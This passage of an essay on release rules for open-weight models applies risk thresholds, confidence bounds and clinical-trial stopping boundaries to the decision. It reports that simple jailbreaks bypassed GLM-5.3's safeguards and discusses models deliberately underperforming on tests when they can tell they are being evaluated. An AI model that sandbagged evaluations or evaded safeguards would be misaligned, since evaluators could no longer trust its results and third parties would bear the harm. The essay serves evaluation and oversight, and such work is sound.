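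The same vagueness affects their advice on how much testing a model needs. They recommend the most intensive evaluation and outside audits for a model that exceeds the closed frontier, standard evaluations for one that matches it, and lighter measures for one well below it. GLM-5.3 was either well below the frontier or close to it, depending on how one scores the same hacking test.

A developer can use judgement and still have a firm rule if it makes the judgement early enough. E, T and R are unlikely to change much in twelve weeks, so the hypothetical developer can assess them before week 1, decide what level of C is acceptable given them, and write that level down as a number. After that, it only has to measure C.

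### The numbers that Raman and colleagues propose

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk. Raman and colleagues tried to supply some. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they would call a model's risk intolerable if it meets any applicable criterion at any stage of an attack:

| What the evaluation measures | Threshold | Invented example |
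|---|---|---|
| An attacker's chance of success | An increase of at least 25 percentage points | From 5% to 30% |
| Accuracy, completeness or similar qualities of an attack plan | An increase of at least 25 percentage points | From 40% to 65% |
| Performance compared with human experts | At least half the gap between non-experts and experts, if that is at least 10 points | Non-experts 20%, experts 60%, threshold 40% |

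Raman and colleagues deliberately set their thresholds below the most severe danger, partly to leave a margin for open weights. Their limit, a 25-point increase, roughly matches what Anthropic once called its yellow line. Anthropic's red line was a model that brought non-experts up to expert level. Raman and colleagues also suggest stricter limits for biology than for hacking, because defences against biological threats take longer to build.

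Even so, 25 points is a large increase to require when the starting chance is low. A model that raised an amateur's chance from almost zero to 20 per cent would cross Karnofsky's tripwire of 10 per cent, but not the 25-point threshold.

If a developer applies the threshold to each stage separately, small increases can also combine. Suppose a hypothetical attack has four independent stages, and an amateur has a 50 per cent chance of getting through each, so the chance of completing all four is about 6 per cent. If a model raises the chance at each stage to 74 per cent, every increase is below 25 points, but the chance of completing the attack rises to about 30 per cent. This suggests that a developer should estimate the chance of completing the whole attack as well as each stage.

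For hacking, Raman and colleagues offer only descriptions, such as a model with enough expertise to help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks. These concerns are sensible, but a developer still has to choose a test and decide what score would match each description. No common standard exists, and as Özcan and colleagues observe, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

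### Three rules for one score

GLM-5.3 shows how much depends on that decision. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), introduced in May, tests a model on 41 known security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model sees the fix for each flaw and must work out how to attack the unfixed version. The benchmark divides an attack into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code on the machine, and checks each step automatically.

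Z.ai's model card reports a score of 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3. The score averages how far the model got on each of the 41 flaws, so it doesn't mean that the model completed 54 per cent of the attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 per cent, Moonshot's downloadable Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, and the best closed model in the comparison scored 78.0 per cent. These are Z.ai's own figures, but the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, also put Kimi K3 at 32 per cent.

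Here are three invented rules that a careful developer might have adopted:

| Rule | GLM-5.3's result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling: halt at 50% or above | 54.4% | Halt |
| Open-model comparison: halt if more than 10 points above the best downloadable model | 22.2 points above Kimi K3 | Halt |
| Closed-model comparison: proceed if at least 20 points below the best closed model | 23.6 points below | Proceed |

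Each rule is defensible. The fixed ceiling limits how much hacking skill becomes freely available. The open-model comparison limits how much a single release adds. The closed-model comparison is based on the idea that defenders with access to much stronger hosted models can stay ahead of attackers who use the weaker download. After seeing the score of 54.4 per cent, a developer that wanted to publish could sincerely defend the closed-model comparison, and a critic could just as sincerely defend either of the others. The developer can therefore show that the score affected its decision only if it chose the rule before knowing the score.

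The closed-model comparison seems the weakest of the three for deciding on open weights, because attackers can't use a closed model as freely as a downloaded one. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, and that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The authors work for Anthropic, which sells closed models, but their point doesn't depend on the exact figures, because a strong hosted model that refuses an attacker adds little to what the attacker can already do.

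The rule also has to specify the baseline exactly. A developer that wrote its rule in June would have named GLM-5.2 as the best downloadable model, which CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 at the end of July. GLM-5.3 fails against either model with a 10-point allowance, but with a 25-point allowance it would fail against GLM-5.2, which it beat by 30 points, and pass against Kimi K3.

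How the developer counts success matters as much as the baseline. Anthropic also ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and counted complete attacks as successes. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2 per cent), compared with 56 of 410 (13.7 per cent) for Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had restricted to trusted defenders.

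On this count, two of the decisions change. GLM-5.3 is far below the 50 per cent ceiling, so the fixed ceiling no longer causes a halt. It is only 1.5 points behind Mythos Preview, so it no longer meets the closed-model criterion for proceeding, which requires a 20-point gap. No model could meet that criterion, because Mythos Preview itself scores only 13.7 per cent. The developer therefore has to set each threshold together with its endpoint, since the threshold has no meaning without it.

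Success rates can also differ greatly depending on whether they count attempts or flaws. Lee and Brumley found that Mythos Preview achieved a complete attack on 18 of the 41 flaws, or 44 per cent. An attacker who can try many times cares more about whether any attempt works, so the number of flaws successfully attacked is probably the better guide to what downloaded weights make possible. The set-ups may also have differed in other ways.

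### Allowing for chance

A test is a sample of the tasks an attacker might attempt, so a model's score is an estimate of its true success rate. Suppose the threshold is 50 per cent and the model solves 42 of 100 tasks. It may have been lucky with the selection. A one-sided 95 per cent upper bound shows how high the true rate could plausibly be:

upper bound ≈ p + 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of tasks solved and n the number of tasks. For 42 of 100, this gives 0.42 + 0.08, or about 50 per cent, so the developer can't confidently place the model below the threshold. For 168 of 400, which is the same rate, the bound is about 46 per cent, and the model clears it.

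Raman and colleagues mention comparing the threshold with either the average result or the upper end of the confidence interval. The difference is largest for a model right at the threshold. If the threshold and the model's true rate are both 50 per cent, the average result will fall below 50 about half the time. A developer that looks only at the average will therefore wrongly proceed in about half of such cases, compared with about 5 per cent if it uses the upper bound.

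Using the upper bound can also hold back acceptable models if the test is small. A model with a true rate of 42 per cent would have an upper bound below the 50 per cent threshold about 46 per cent of the time on a test of 100 tasks, and about 94 per cent of the time on a test of 400. A developer that wants to publish therefore has a reason to write more tasks, which it would not have if it compared only the score with the threshold.

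When the interval overlaps the threshold, Raman and colleagues recommend more testing with a larger sample. In a release rule, this corresponds to a hold whose purpose is to do that testing.

Using a confidence bound for GLM-5.3 removes part of the disagreement between the three rules. Z.ai's card doesn't give the spread of scores across the 41 flaws. If the standard deviation were 30 points (an invented figure), the upper bound on the model's score of 54.4 per cent would be about 62 per cent. That is 16 points below the best closed model, even if the closed model's score were exact. The closed-model comparison would then require a hold, and the model could not proceed under any of the three rules.

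The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, which they often aren't. Anthropic made 410 attempts, ten at each of 41 flaws, and a model that succeeds once on a flaw is likely to succeed on it again. The upper bound on GLM-5.3's rate would be about 15 per cent if all the attempts were independent, and about 21 per cent if repeated attempts at the same flaw added no information. A developer that wants a narrower interval should add new flaws to the test before adding more attempts at the existing ones.

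Marginal thresholds, which apply to the difference between two models' scores, are harder to test because both scores are uncertain. If two models each solve about 42 per cent of a different set of 400 tasks, the margin of error on the difference is nearly 6 points, compared with 4 for a single score. Giving both models the same tasks usually reduces this margin. The 1.5-point gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview could easily be due to chance.

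### Allowing for capability the testers missed

A confidence bound covers luck in the choice of tasks. It doesn't cover the possibility that attackers will get more out of the model than the testers did, and no number of extra tasks will reveal a capability that the testers don't know how to draw out. The developer has to add a separate margin:

score + margin for chance + margin for missed capability < threshold

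With a 10-point margin for missed capability, the model that solved 168 of 400 tasks would reach 56 per cent and no longer fall below the 50 per cent threshold.

Some evidence exists on how large this margin should be, but it varies widely. Better tools make some difference. In Lee and Brumley's tests, GPT-5.5 used one flaw to take control of the program with a standard set of tools, and with its developer's own software it also used that flaw to run its own code. No other publicly available model completed an attack with either setup. Coaching during the task helped some models and hindered others.

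More time also helps, but some models gain more than others. On ExploitGym, another hacking benchmark, GLM-5.3 solved 105 of 869 tasks with a two-hour limit and 130 with a six-hour limit, an increase from 12 to 15 per cent. Another model in Z.ai's table went from 36 to 70. A developer that tests with a short limit could underestimate some models by half.

The most worrying evidence concerns further training. According to Z.ai's model card, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains came from the training that followed. Its ExploitBench score rose by 30 points. An attacker who downloaded GLM-5.2 would have started not far from where Z.ai did. However, few attackers have Z.ai's staff, data or computers, and when OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for hacking, the model barely improved. A 30-point gain is therefore closer to a worst case than to a typical one, and a developer that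 assumed it for every model would halt almost every strong one.

A more practical approach is for the developer to measure the gap between its own results and those of an outside team that repeats its tests without knowing its methods. If the outside team gets the model to score 8 points higher, the margin should be at least 8 points, because some attackers will have more time than the team did.

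No margin is reliable if the model deliberately does badly on tests. Raman and colleagues propose an early-warning threshold, reached when a model can tell whether it is being tested or in real use at least 60 per cent of the time. Random guessing would average 50 per cent, and would reach 60 on a set of 100 questions only about 3 per cent of the time. They have low confidence in the number, partly because a model skilled enough to hide its abilities could hide this one too, by answering at random. A score below 60 per cent therefore doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance, but a score of 60 per cent or more is still a good reason to hold the release, since it casts doubt on every other result.

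A cautious threshold, a strict confidence bound and a large allowance for missed capability can together create a rule that no useful model can pass. The developer should therefore work out the highest score that would let it proceed, and check that a model it considers harmless would score no higher.

### The invented developer's thresholds

The hypothetical developer sets its thresholds before week 1. All the numbers are invented.

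For biology, it finds that non-experts with internet access answer 20 per cent of its questions correctly and experts answer 60 per cent. It adopts the halfway point, 40 per cent, as its absolute threshold. For hacking, it chooses 50 per cent. It allows 5 points for missed capability in biology and 10 in hacking, where time and tools seem to matter more. The upper bounds on the two scores must therefore be below 35 and 40 per cent for the developer to publish. In numbers of tasks:

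| Endpoint | Proceed | Hold | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (150 questions) | 43 or fewer correct | 44 to 59 | 60 or more |
| Hacking (60 tasks) | 18 or fewer solved | 19 to 29 | 30 or more |
| Misuse | No confirmed serious case | A case not yet assessed | One case of serious help that the best downloadable model would not have given |
| Detection (100 planted attempts) | 40 or more caught | 39 or fewer | Does not apply |

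The developer also halts if its model scores more than 10 points above the best downloadable model in biology or hacking after both models are adversarially fine-tuned.

The developer uses the plain score to decide whether to halt, but it publishes the weights only if the score plus both margins stays under the threshold. It therefore needs less evidence to halt than to proceed. The halt thresholds apply at weeks 4 and 12, while the proceed thresholds apply only at week 12. The developer could therefore open a model with 50 correct biology answers to the public in week 5, but could not publish its weights on that result.

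If a developer catches 40 of 100 planted misuse attempts, its true catch rate is probably above 30 per cent. If it then finds no misuse among its 3,000 sampled accounts, the upper bound on the rate of misuse is about 0.3 per cent.

The hacking test is the weakest part of the plan because it has only 60 tasks. The model has to score 30 per cent or less to clear a threshold of 50, whereas with 240 tasks it could score up to 34 per cent. If the developer expects a score between those two figures, writing another 180 tasks before week 1 would be cheaper than a four-week hold.

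## Repeated checks and stopping boundaries

The hypothetical developer set its thresholds to give a dangerous model about a 5 per cent chance of passing, but that figure holds only if the developer applies them once. Under clause 4 it can hold at week 12 and decide again at weeks 16 and 20, so a dangerous model gets up to three chances to pass by luck. Medical statisticians have worked on the same problem since the 1950s, because doctors want to check a trial's results before the trial ends.

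### Why more looks produce more errors

Suppose a trial compares two equally good drugs. Statisticians calculate Z by dividing the observed difference in results by its standard error (the typical size of a difference due to chance). Z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 in 5 per cent of such trials. A doctor who checks once, at the end, and declares one drug better whenever Z is outside that range will therefore be wrong in 5 per cent of these trials.

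A doctor who checks several times and stops at the first such result will be wrong more often. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe studied this mathematically in 1969, and McPherson explained it more simply in 1974, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. These are the error rates for equally spaced looks, as Pocock (1978) gives them in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*:

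| Looks, each at the 5% level | Chance of a false conclusion |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

With unlimited looks, the doctor is certain to declare a winner eventually.

Five independent tests would give an error rate of about 23 per cent, as with the five independent endpoints earlier. The rate for five looks at one trial is lower because each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree. Similarly, when a developer retests its model, its error rate climbs towards 23 per cent if it discards the old results and runs a fresh test each time, but climbs more slowly if it adds new tasks to the old ones and scores them together.

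*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) simulated a trial of two equally good treatments. The difference between the groups was not significant after 142 participants per group, but it became significant after 143, with 45 successes against 29. At the end of the trial, the same difference of 16 successes was well within the range of chance.

In Pocock's survey of cancer trials, 33 of 40 investigators had looked at results while the trial was running. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

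### Three boundaries for five looks

The usual remedy is a stopping boundary, a value that Z must cross at each look for the trial to stop. Suppose the data arrive in five equal batches, and Z*₁ to Z*₅ are the results of each batch on its own. After k batches, the combined result is

Z_k = (Z*₁ + … + Z*_k)/√k

If the drugs are equally good, each batch result varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The statistician needs critical values c₁ to c₅ for which

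P(|Z_k| ≥ c_k at one or more of the five looks) = 0.05

One equation can't determine five unknowns, so the statistician also has to choose a shape for the boundary. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, compare three common choices:

- **Pocock:** the critical value is the same at every look.
- **O'Brien-Fleming:** the limit on the running total Z*₁ + … + Z*_k is the same at every look. Since this total equals √k × Z_k, the critical value is a constant divided by √k, so it starts high and falls.
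- **Haybittle-Peto:** the critical value is very high at every look except the last, which uses the ordinary 1.96.

A computer finds the constant for the first two by working through the looks in order. It calculates the chance of crossing at the first look, adds the second batch to the cases that did not cross, calculates the chance of crossing at the second look, and so on. It then adjusts the constant until the five chances add up to 5 per cent.

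| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3.50 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 1.96 |

The O'Brien-Fleming values follow the formula 2.04 × √(5/k). The Haybittle-Peto values are a rule of thumb, and their total error is slightly above 5 per cent.

Pocock's boundary makes it easiest to stop early but requires a stricter test at the end. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary makes it very hard to stop early and leaves the final test almost unchanged, which suits trials where the first results are few and may not be typical.

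The choice of boundary can decide whether a result counts as significant. Pocock applied his method to a trial of two drug combinations for advanced lymphoma, in which tumours shrank in 34 per cent of patients on one and 53 per cent on the other. The final Z was 2.06. The result was interesting but inconclusive by his boundary, which required 2.41. It would have been significant by the other two, which required 2.04 and 1.96. Each boundary keeps the error rate near 5 per cent only if the investigators commit to it before they see the result.

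### Error spending and unplanned looks

These boundaries assume that the looks come at equal intervals, but in real trials they rarely do. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial gave 3,837 heart attack survivors either propranolol or a placebo, and planned seven looks with an O'Brien-Fleming boundary. At the sixth look, Z was 2.82, above the critical value of 2.23, and the trial ended almost a year early. Critics then pointed out that the committee had met by the calendar, so the number of deaths between meetings had varied. The committee might also have wanted an extra meeting, which the boundary did not allow for.

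Lan and DeMets solved this by treating the 5 per cent as a budget. Let t be the share of the planned information that has arrived, such as the number of deaths so far divided by the number expected by the end. Before the trial, the investigators choose a spending function α(t), which gives the total error they may have used up by that point. It starts at zero and reaches 5 per cent when t = 1. Two functions approximate the older boundaries:

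- O'Brien-Fleming type: α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√t)
- Pocock type: α(t) = 0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. At five equally spaced looks, the functions give:

| Information so far | O'Brien-Fleming type, error spent | Pocock type, error spent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.001% | 1.5% |
| 40% | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| 60% | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| 80% | 2.8% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

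At each check, investigators using an alpha-spending function subtract the type I error already used from the total allowed by that point, then set a critical value that uses up the difference. They don't have to know in advance how many checks there will be or when.

Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial of clot removal after stroke in which the choice of function determined whether enrolment stopped early. After 174 of a planned 690 patients, Z was about 2.9. The stopping boundary in the trial's plan was about 2.24 at that point, so enrolment stopped. With an O'Brien-Fleming type function, the boundary would have been 1.96/√0.25, or 3.92, and the trial would have continued.

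This flexibility could tempt investigators to add looks whenever the result is close to the boundary. DeMets and Lan report that doubling the number of looks in response to a strong trend barely changes the error rate with either of the two functions above. An investigator determined to abuse the method could double the error rate if the function were badly chosen.

### Different boundaries for benefit and harm

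The stopping boundaries for benefit and harm need not be symmetrical, because wrongly concluding that a treatment works may be more or less serious than wrongly concluding that it harms. The Women's Health Initiative (WHI), a US research programme, gave 8,506 women aged 50 to 79 a daily pill of estrogen and progestin, and 8,102 others a placebo. Researchers hoped the hormones would prevent heart disease and feared they would cause breast cancer. A data monitoring committee independent of the investigators reviewed the results every six months from 1997. The trial was due to end in 2005.

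*Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) describes how the committee helped to set its own boundaries. Statisticians made up sets of results that the trial might show two-thirds of the way through. For each set, the members said whether they would stop the trial, would continue it or could not decide. A developer could do the same before its first stage, since the exercise takes little effort and reveals disagreements while nobody has a stake in the answer.

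The final plan allowed a total error of 5 per cent for benefit but 10 per cent for harm, because the participants were healthy volunteers whom the trial had a special duty to protect. Both boundaries had the O'Brien-Fleming shape. For harms other than breast cancer, the plan divided the 10 per cent among seven outcomes, since each was another chance of a false alarm. It also required support from an overall index, which counted each woman's first serious event of any monitored kind. Stopping for benefit required the index to cross its own boundary, while stopping for harm required only that it fall below −1.

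In spring 2002, at the tenth look, the figures were as follows. A positive Z means that the women on hormones did better.

| Test | Boundary | Result | Crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, benefit | 2.68 | −1.23 | No |
| Overall index, benefit | 2.32 | −1.62 | No |
| Breast cancer, harm | −2.32 | −3.19 | Yes |
| Stroke, harm | −3.25 | −2.33 | No |
| Blood clot in the lung, harm | −3.25 | −2.17 | No |
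| Overall index, harm | −1.00 | −1.62 | Yes |

The next meeting was about eight weeks away, so the statisticians added two more months of data to check whether the result would last. The breast cancer figure weakened to −2.92 but was still beyond the boundary. On 31 May the committee recommended stopping, and the trial ended about three years early.

*Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) estimated that among 10,000 women taking the hormones for a year, there would be eight more breast cancers, seven more cases of heart disease, eight more strokes and eight more clots in the lung, but six fewer colorectal cancers and five fewer hip fractures. The estimated increase in breast cancer was 26 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 59 per cent. Adjusting for the repeated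 checks of the data widened that interval to between a 17 per cent decrease and a 92 per cent increase.

Some critics therefore doubted the breast cancer finding. But the trial had stopped on a different statistic, which gave more weight to later years and showed stronger evidence. Longer follow-up supports the committee. *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* reports a 28 per cent increase in breast cancer, with an interval from 11 to 48 per cent.

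The designers expected the hormones to act slowly, so the same weighting discounted early differences. This made the statistic slow to reflect an apparent increase in heart disease risk during the first years on the pills. After another trial found similar early harm in women with heart disease, the committee asked for an unweighted version as well. It rejected other changes justified mainly by the WHI's own results, because these could have raised the error rate.

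The WHI also ran a trial of estrogen alone in 10,739 women who had undergone a hysterectomy. By late 2003 no result had crossed a stopping boundary, though the test statistic for stroke was close, at −2.54 against a boundary of −2.79. The committee could not agree on whether to continue. The US institute that funded the trial consulted a second group and stopped the trial in February 2004, because of the strokes and the lack of any benefit for the heart.

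### The strict boundary belongs on publication

A developer should set a strict boundary for proceeding and a loose one for halting, because it can't withdraw weights once they are published. A false claim of benefit in a drug trial is also serious, but doctors can stop prescribing the drug when better evidence arrives.

The developer starts by assuming that the model is too dangerous to publish, and proceeds only if such a model would be very unlikely to produce test results this reassuring. The 5 per cent is then the total chance of a false proceed, and the developer has to divide it among all the occasions on which it could decide to publish.

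Halting needs no such correction. Comparing the plain score with the threshold at every look will produce more false halts, but each one delays the release by only weeks or months, and the developer can then adopt a new rule. The plain score would also rarely halt a clearly acceptable model. A model with a true success rate of 30 per cent on the hacking tasks would reach the halt threshold of 30 out of 60 less than once in a thousand tests.

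The developer shouldn't copy the WHI's overall index. A woman taking hormones may reasonably accept a higher risk of one disease in exchange for a lower risk of another, but a lower risk of one danger from a model doesn't offset a higher risk of another. That is why the developer's rule already halts on a single failing result.

The release plan should also allow the adjudicator to halt a release when no boundary has been crossed, but not to publish when the proceed condition has not been met. Ciolino and colleagues regard trial boundaries as guides that a committee can overrule in light of other evidence, and the estrogen-alone trial shows why this discretion is useful.

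The release stays on hold while results fall between the two boundaries, and in a sequential test this can last forever. Abraham Wald's 1945 test, which manufacturers used for quality control, continues for as long as the results stay in a "zone of indifference" between two hypotheses. According to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, few clinical trials adopted it, possibly because it may never reach a decision if the true effect lies between the two hypotheses. Clause 4 avoids this by ending the hold at week 20.

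### Dose escalation, a closer analogue

A staged release resembles a first trial of a cancer drug more than it resembles the WHI. Such a trial has no placebo group. Its investigators want to find a safe dose, and they raise the dose in steps. The most common method is the 3+3 design, which accounted for about 97 per cent of these trials published in 2007 and 2008, according to Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*. At each dose:

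1. The investigators treat three patients.
2. If none has a severe side effect, they move to the next dose.
3. If two or more do, they stop.
4. If exactly one does, they treat three more patients at the same dose. They move up if none of the new patients has a severe side effect, and otherwise stop.

These outcomes correspond to proceed, halt and hold. The hold in step 4 has a fixed size and a definite end.

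If p is the true rate of severe side effects at a dose, the chance of moving up is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

The first term is the chance that all three patients are well. The second is the chance that exactly one is not, multiplied by the chance that the next three are all well. For a rate of 30 per cent, this gives 0.343 + 0.441 × 0.343, or about 49 per cent.

| True rate of severe side effects | Chance of moving to a higher dose |
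|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% |

In *A phase I study of pazopanib in combination with escalating doses* (2017), Chow, Santana-Davila and colleagues give the same figures for their trial of a thyroid cancer treatment. One of their first three patients had a severe reaction, so they treated three more at the same dose. They did not pursue the combination after further side effects and slow recruitment.

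The 3+3 design is easy to follow but unreliable. According to *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics*, it in effect targets a dose that causes severe reactions in roughly 17 to 26 per cent of patients. Yet investigators will move on to a higher dose about half the time even when the current dose has a rate of 30 per cent. Jaki and colleagues note that one severe reaction in three patients is compatible with a true rate from 1 to 91 per cent. They advise against the design and prefer methods that combine the results from all doses in one statistical model.

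A release rule can be simple to state but poor at catching danger. If a developer agrees to publish a model unless at least one of three outside teams breaks it, a model that half of all such teams could break would pass 12.5 per cent of the time. The developer should therefore work out how often its rule would pass models that are easier or harder to break before adopting it.

The calculation also shows that more checks don't always mean more errors. If three successive doses each had a rate of 30 per cent, the drug would get past all three only about 12 per cent of the time. A model that has to pass different tests at successive stages is also less likely to get through by luck. The error grows when the developer repeats one step until the model passes, which the developer could do during a hold.

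### Where the medical analogy fails

A developer that counts misuse of its model has no control group of similar people who lack the model. By the end of the WHI's hormone trial, 166 women on the pills and 124 on the placebo had developed breast cancer. Without the placebo group, nobody could have told how many of the 166 cases the pills had caused. The developer's capability tests already compare the model with the best downloadable one, but it can't make the same comparison for what real users do. Early cancer trials also lack a control group, but a severe reaction soon after taking a new drug is easier to attribute to the drug than a cyberattack is to a model, because the attack might have happened anyway.

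Stopping boundaries assume that the underlying rate stays about the same between checks. Attackers can break this assumption, as a tumour in a clinical trial cannot, by waiting until the weights are released. No stopping boundary can correct for that. Capability tests are less affected.

The rate can change even without an adversary. In the first two years of the WHI's hormone trial, 37 women taking the pills and 47 taking the placebo developed breast cancer, and the excess in the pill group appeared only later. A two-year trial might have suggested that the pills protected women from breast cancer. A developer could draw a similarly mistaken conclusion from an eight-week public stage.

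**Dependent observations.** Users of a model copy each other, so their behaviour isn't independent in the way that patients' side effects are. A working method of removing the model's safeguards can spread to thousands of accounts in a day. Suppose the 3,000 accounts in the developer's review belong to 300 groups of ten that share methods, and either everyone in a group misuses the model or no one does. The review then contains only 300 independent observations. If it would catch any misuse but finds none, the upper bound on the rate of misuse is 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

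**Rare catastrophes.** The WHI's committee acted on 276 breast cancers, but a release rule can't wait for that many catastrophes. A short stage will probably contain none, even if the model makes one likely in the long run. If one user in a million would cause a catastrophe with the model, and 50,000 people use it during the public stage, there is a 95 per cent chance that none of them will cause one. This is the main reason to base the decision on capability tests, which can detect a dangerous capability before anyone uses it to cause a catastrophe.

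A developer can borrow the structure of a clinical trial's rules, but the rates of harm that doctors accept are no guide to what it may impose on people who never consented. Early cancer trials usually aim for a dose at which 20 to 33 per cent of patients have severe side effects, according to *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs*. These patients have agreed to take part, and many have no other treatment left. The WHI told its participants about the early heart and stroke risks in 2000 and 2001, and they could stop taking the pills. People who are attacked with the help of a model get no such choice or warning.

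### The invented developer's schedule of looks

The hypothetical developer can now decide when to look and how to divide its 5 per cent. All the numbers are invented.

The developer has up to three opportunities to publish, at weeks 12, 16 and 20, and allows a false proceed rate of 1, 1.5 and 2.5 per cent respectively on each capability test. The chance of at least one false proceed on a given test can't exceed the sum of these rates, so it is at most 5 per cent. Like an O'Brien-Fleming boundary, this division allows only a small part of the total error at the early checks. A more exact calculation would allow slightly higher scores, but this one is easier to check.

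Before week 1 the developer writes 450 biology questions and 180 hacking tasks. It uses the first third of each at week 12 and keeps the rest sealed for a possible hold. At each later look it adds another third and scores all of them together, using the best fine-tuning techniques it has found. To proceed, the model must stay within both limits:

| Look | Biology, correct answers | Hacking, tasks solved |
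|---|---|---|
| Week 12 | 38 or fewer of 150 | 14 or fewer of 60 |
| Week 16, after a hold | 86 or fewer of 300 | 36 or fewer of 120 |
| Week 20, after a second hold | 137 or fewer of 450 | 58 or fewer of 180 |

These limits replace the earlier ones for week 12, which were 43 and 18. The earlier limits allowed for only one look, and they used an approximation that is too generous for small tests. A model with a true hacking rate of 40 per cent, which the developer should not publish, would have solved 18 or fewer of 60 tasks about 7 per cent of the time. The new limits treat models of different strengths as follows:

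| True success rate on hacking tasks | Chance of passing at week 12 | Chance of passing by week 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 79% | Over 99% |
| 30% | 16% | About 79% |
| 40% | 0.5% | Under 4% |

A model at 30 per cent will usually have to go through a hold, even though the developer would be content to publish it. The developer could avoid most of these holds by using all 180 tasks at week 12, but would then have no unseen tasks left for a later test.

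Some holds would be pointless because the model is very unlikely to pass later. Ciolino and colleagues describe conditional power, the chance that a trial will succeed if the rest of the data follow a stated trend. Investigators often consider stopping when it falls below 10 or 20 per cent. Suppose the model solves 25 of 60 hacking tasks at week 12. To pass by week 20, it could solve no more than 33 of the next 120, but at its current rate it would solve about 50, so its chance of passing is roughly one in a thousand. The developer sets the minimum chance of passing at 10 per cent, so it halts at week 12 if the model solves 22 or more hacking tasks or answers 50 or more biology questions correctly. It repeats the calculation at week 16.

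The rest of the schedule is as follows:

- **Every week from week 1:** the developer reviews misuse and checks for leaks. A confirmed serious case does not disappear at the next look as a lucky test score can, so frequent checks mainly find real cases sooner.
- **Week 4:** it applies the original halt thresholds of 60 biology questions and 30 hacking tasks before it opens the model to the public.
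- **Weeks 12, 16 and 20:** it also requires a detection rate of at least 40 per cent, counted over all the misuse attempts it has planted in the public stage so far.
- **The seven days before publication:** it checks every day for halt conditions.
- **Extra looks:** it may add a look at any time in order to halt, but never in order to publish.

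## Who adjudicates

The hypothetical developer's rule now has endpoints, thresholds and a timetable, but applying it still requires judgement. Someone has to decide whether a user's chemistry questions were serious misuse, whether the best downloadable model would have helped that user equally well, and whether the week 11 tests used the most effective fine-tuning techniques. If the developer alone answers these questions, it can reach answers that let it publish, even with every threshold unchanged.

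Clinical trials have a similar problem, because people who have spent years on a treatment usually want it to work. In 1967 an advisory group to the US National Institutes of Health proposed that a formal committee review a trial's results as they came in. This was the origin of the data monitoring committee, which is independent of the trial's sponsor and recommends whether the trial should continue.

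### How a data monitoring committee works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes good practice in *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) and in a draft revision, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). Neither document is binding. US rules require a data monitoring committee only for certain emergency research done without patients' consent, but the 2024 draft strongly recommends one if participants risk death or serious harm.

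The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, usually appoints the committee's members. There can be as few as three. Most committees consist of doctors from the relevant specialties and at least one statistician, and those for high-risk trials may also include an ethicist.

Apart from their fee, members should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor. The 2024 draft extends this to the sponsor's direct competitors. The 2006 guidance also advises against appointing doctors who enrol patients in the trial, because knowing the early results could affect whom they enrol. Both documents warn against appointing people with strong views on the treatment.

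A very strict definition of independence would exclude the people who know most about the subject. This would be a serious problem for weight releases, because many of the specialists who can judge a model's hacking skills have worked with a developer or taken a public position on open weights. The FDA's 2006 guidance treats independence as a matter of degree. It states that committees are rarely, if ever, entirely independent, because the sponsor generally chooses the members, sets their task and pays them.

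A written charter sets out the committee's purpose, the recommendations it can make, its meeting schedule, its quorum and who may see which data. Members should agree to it before the first interim analysis, ideally before the first patient enrols. The 2024 draft adds that the committee should have no part in redesigning the trial once it has seen the results for each treatment group.

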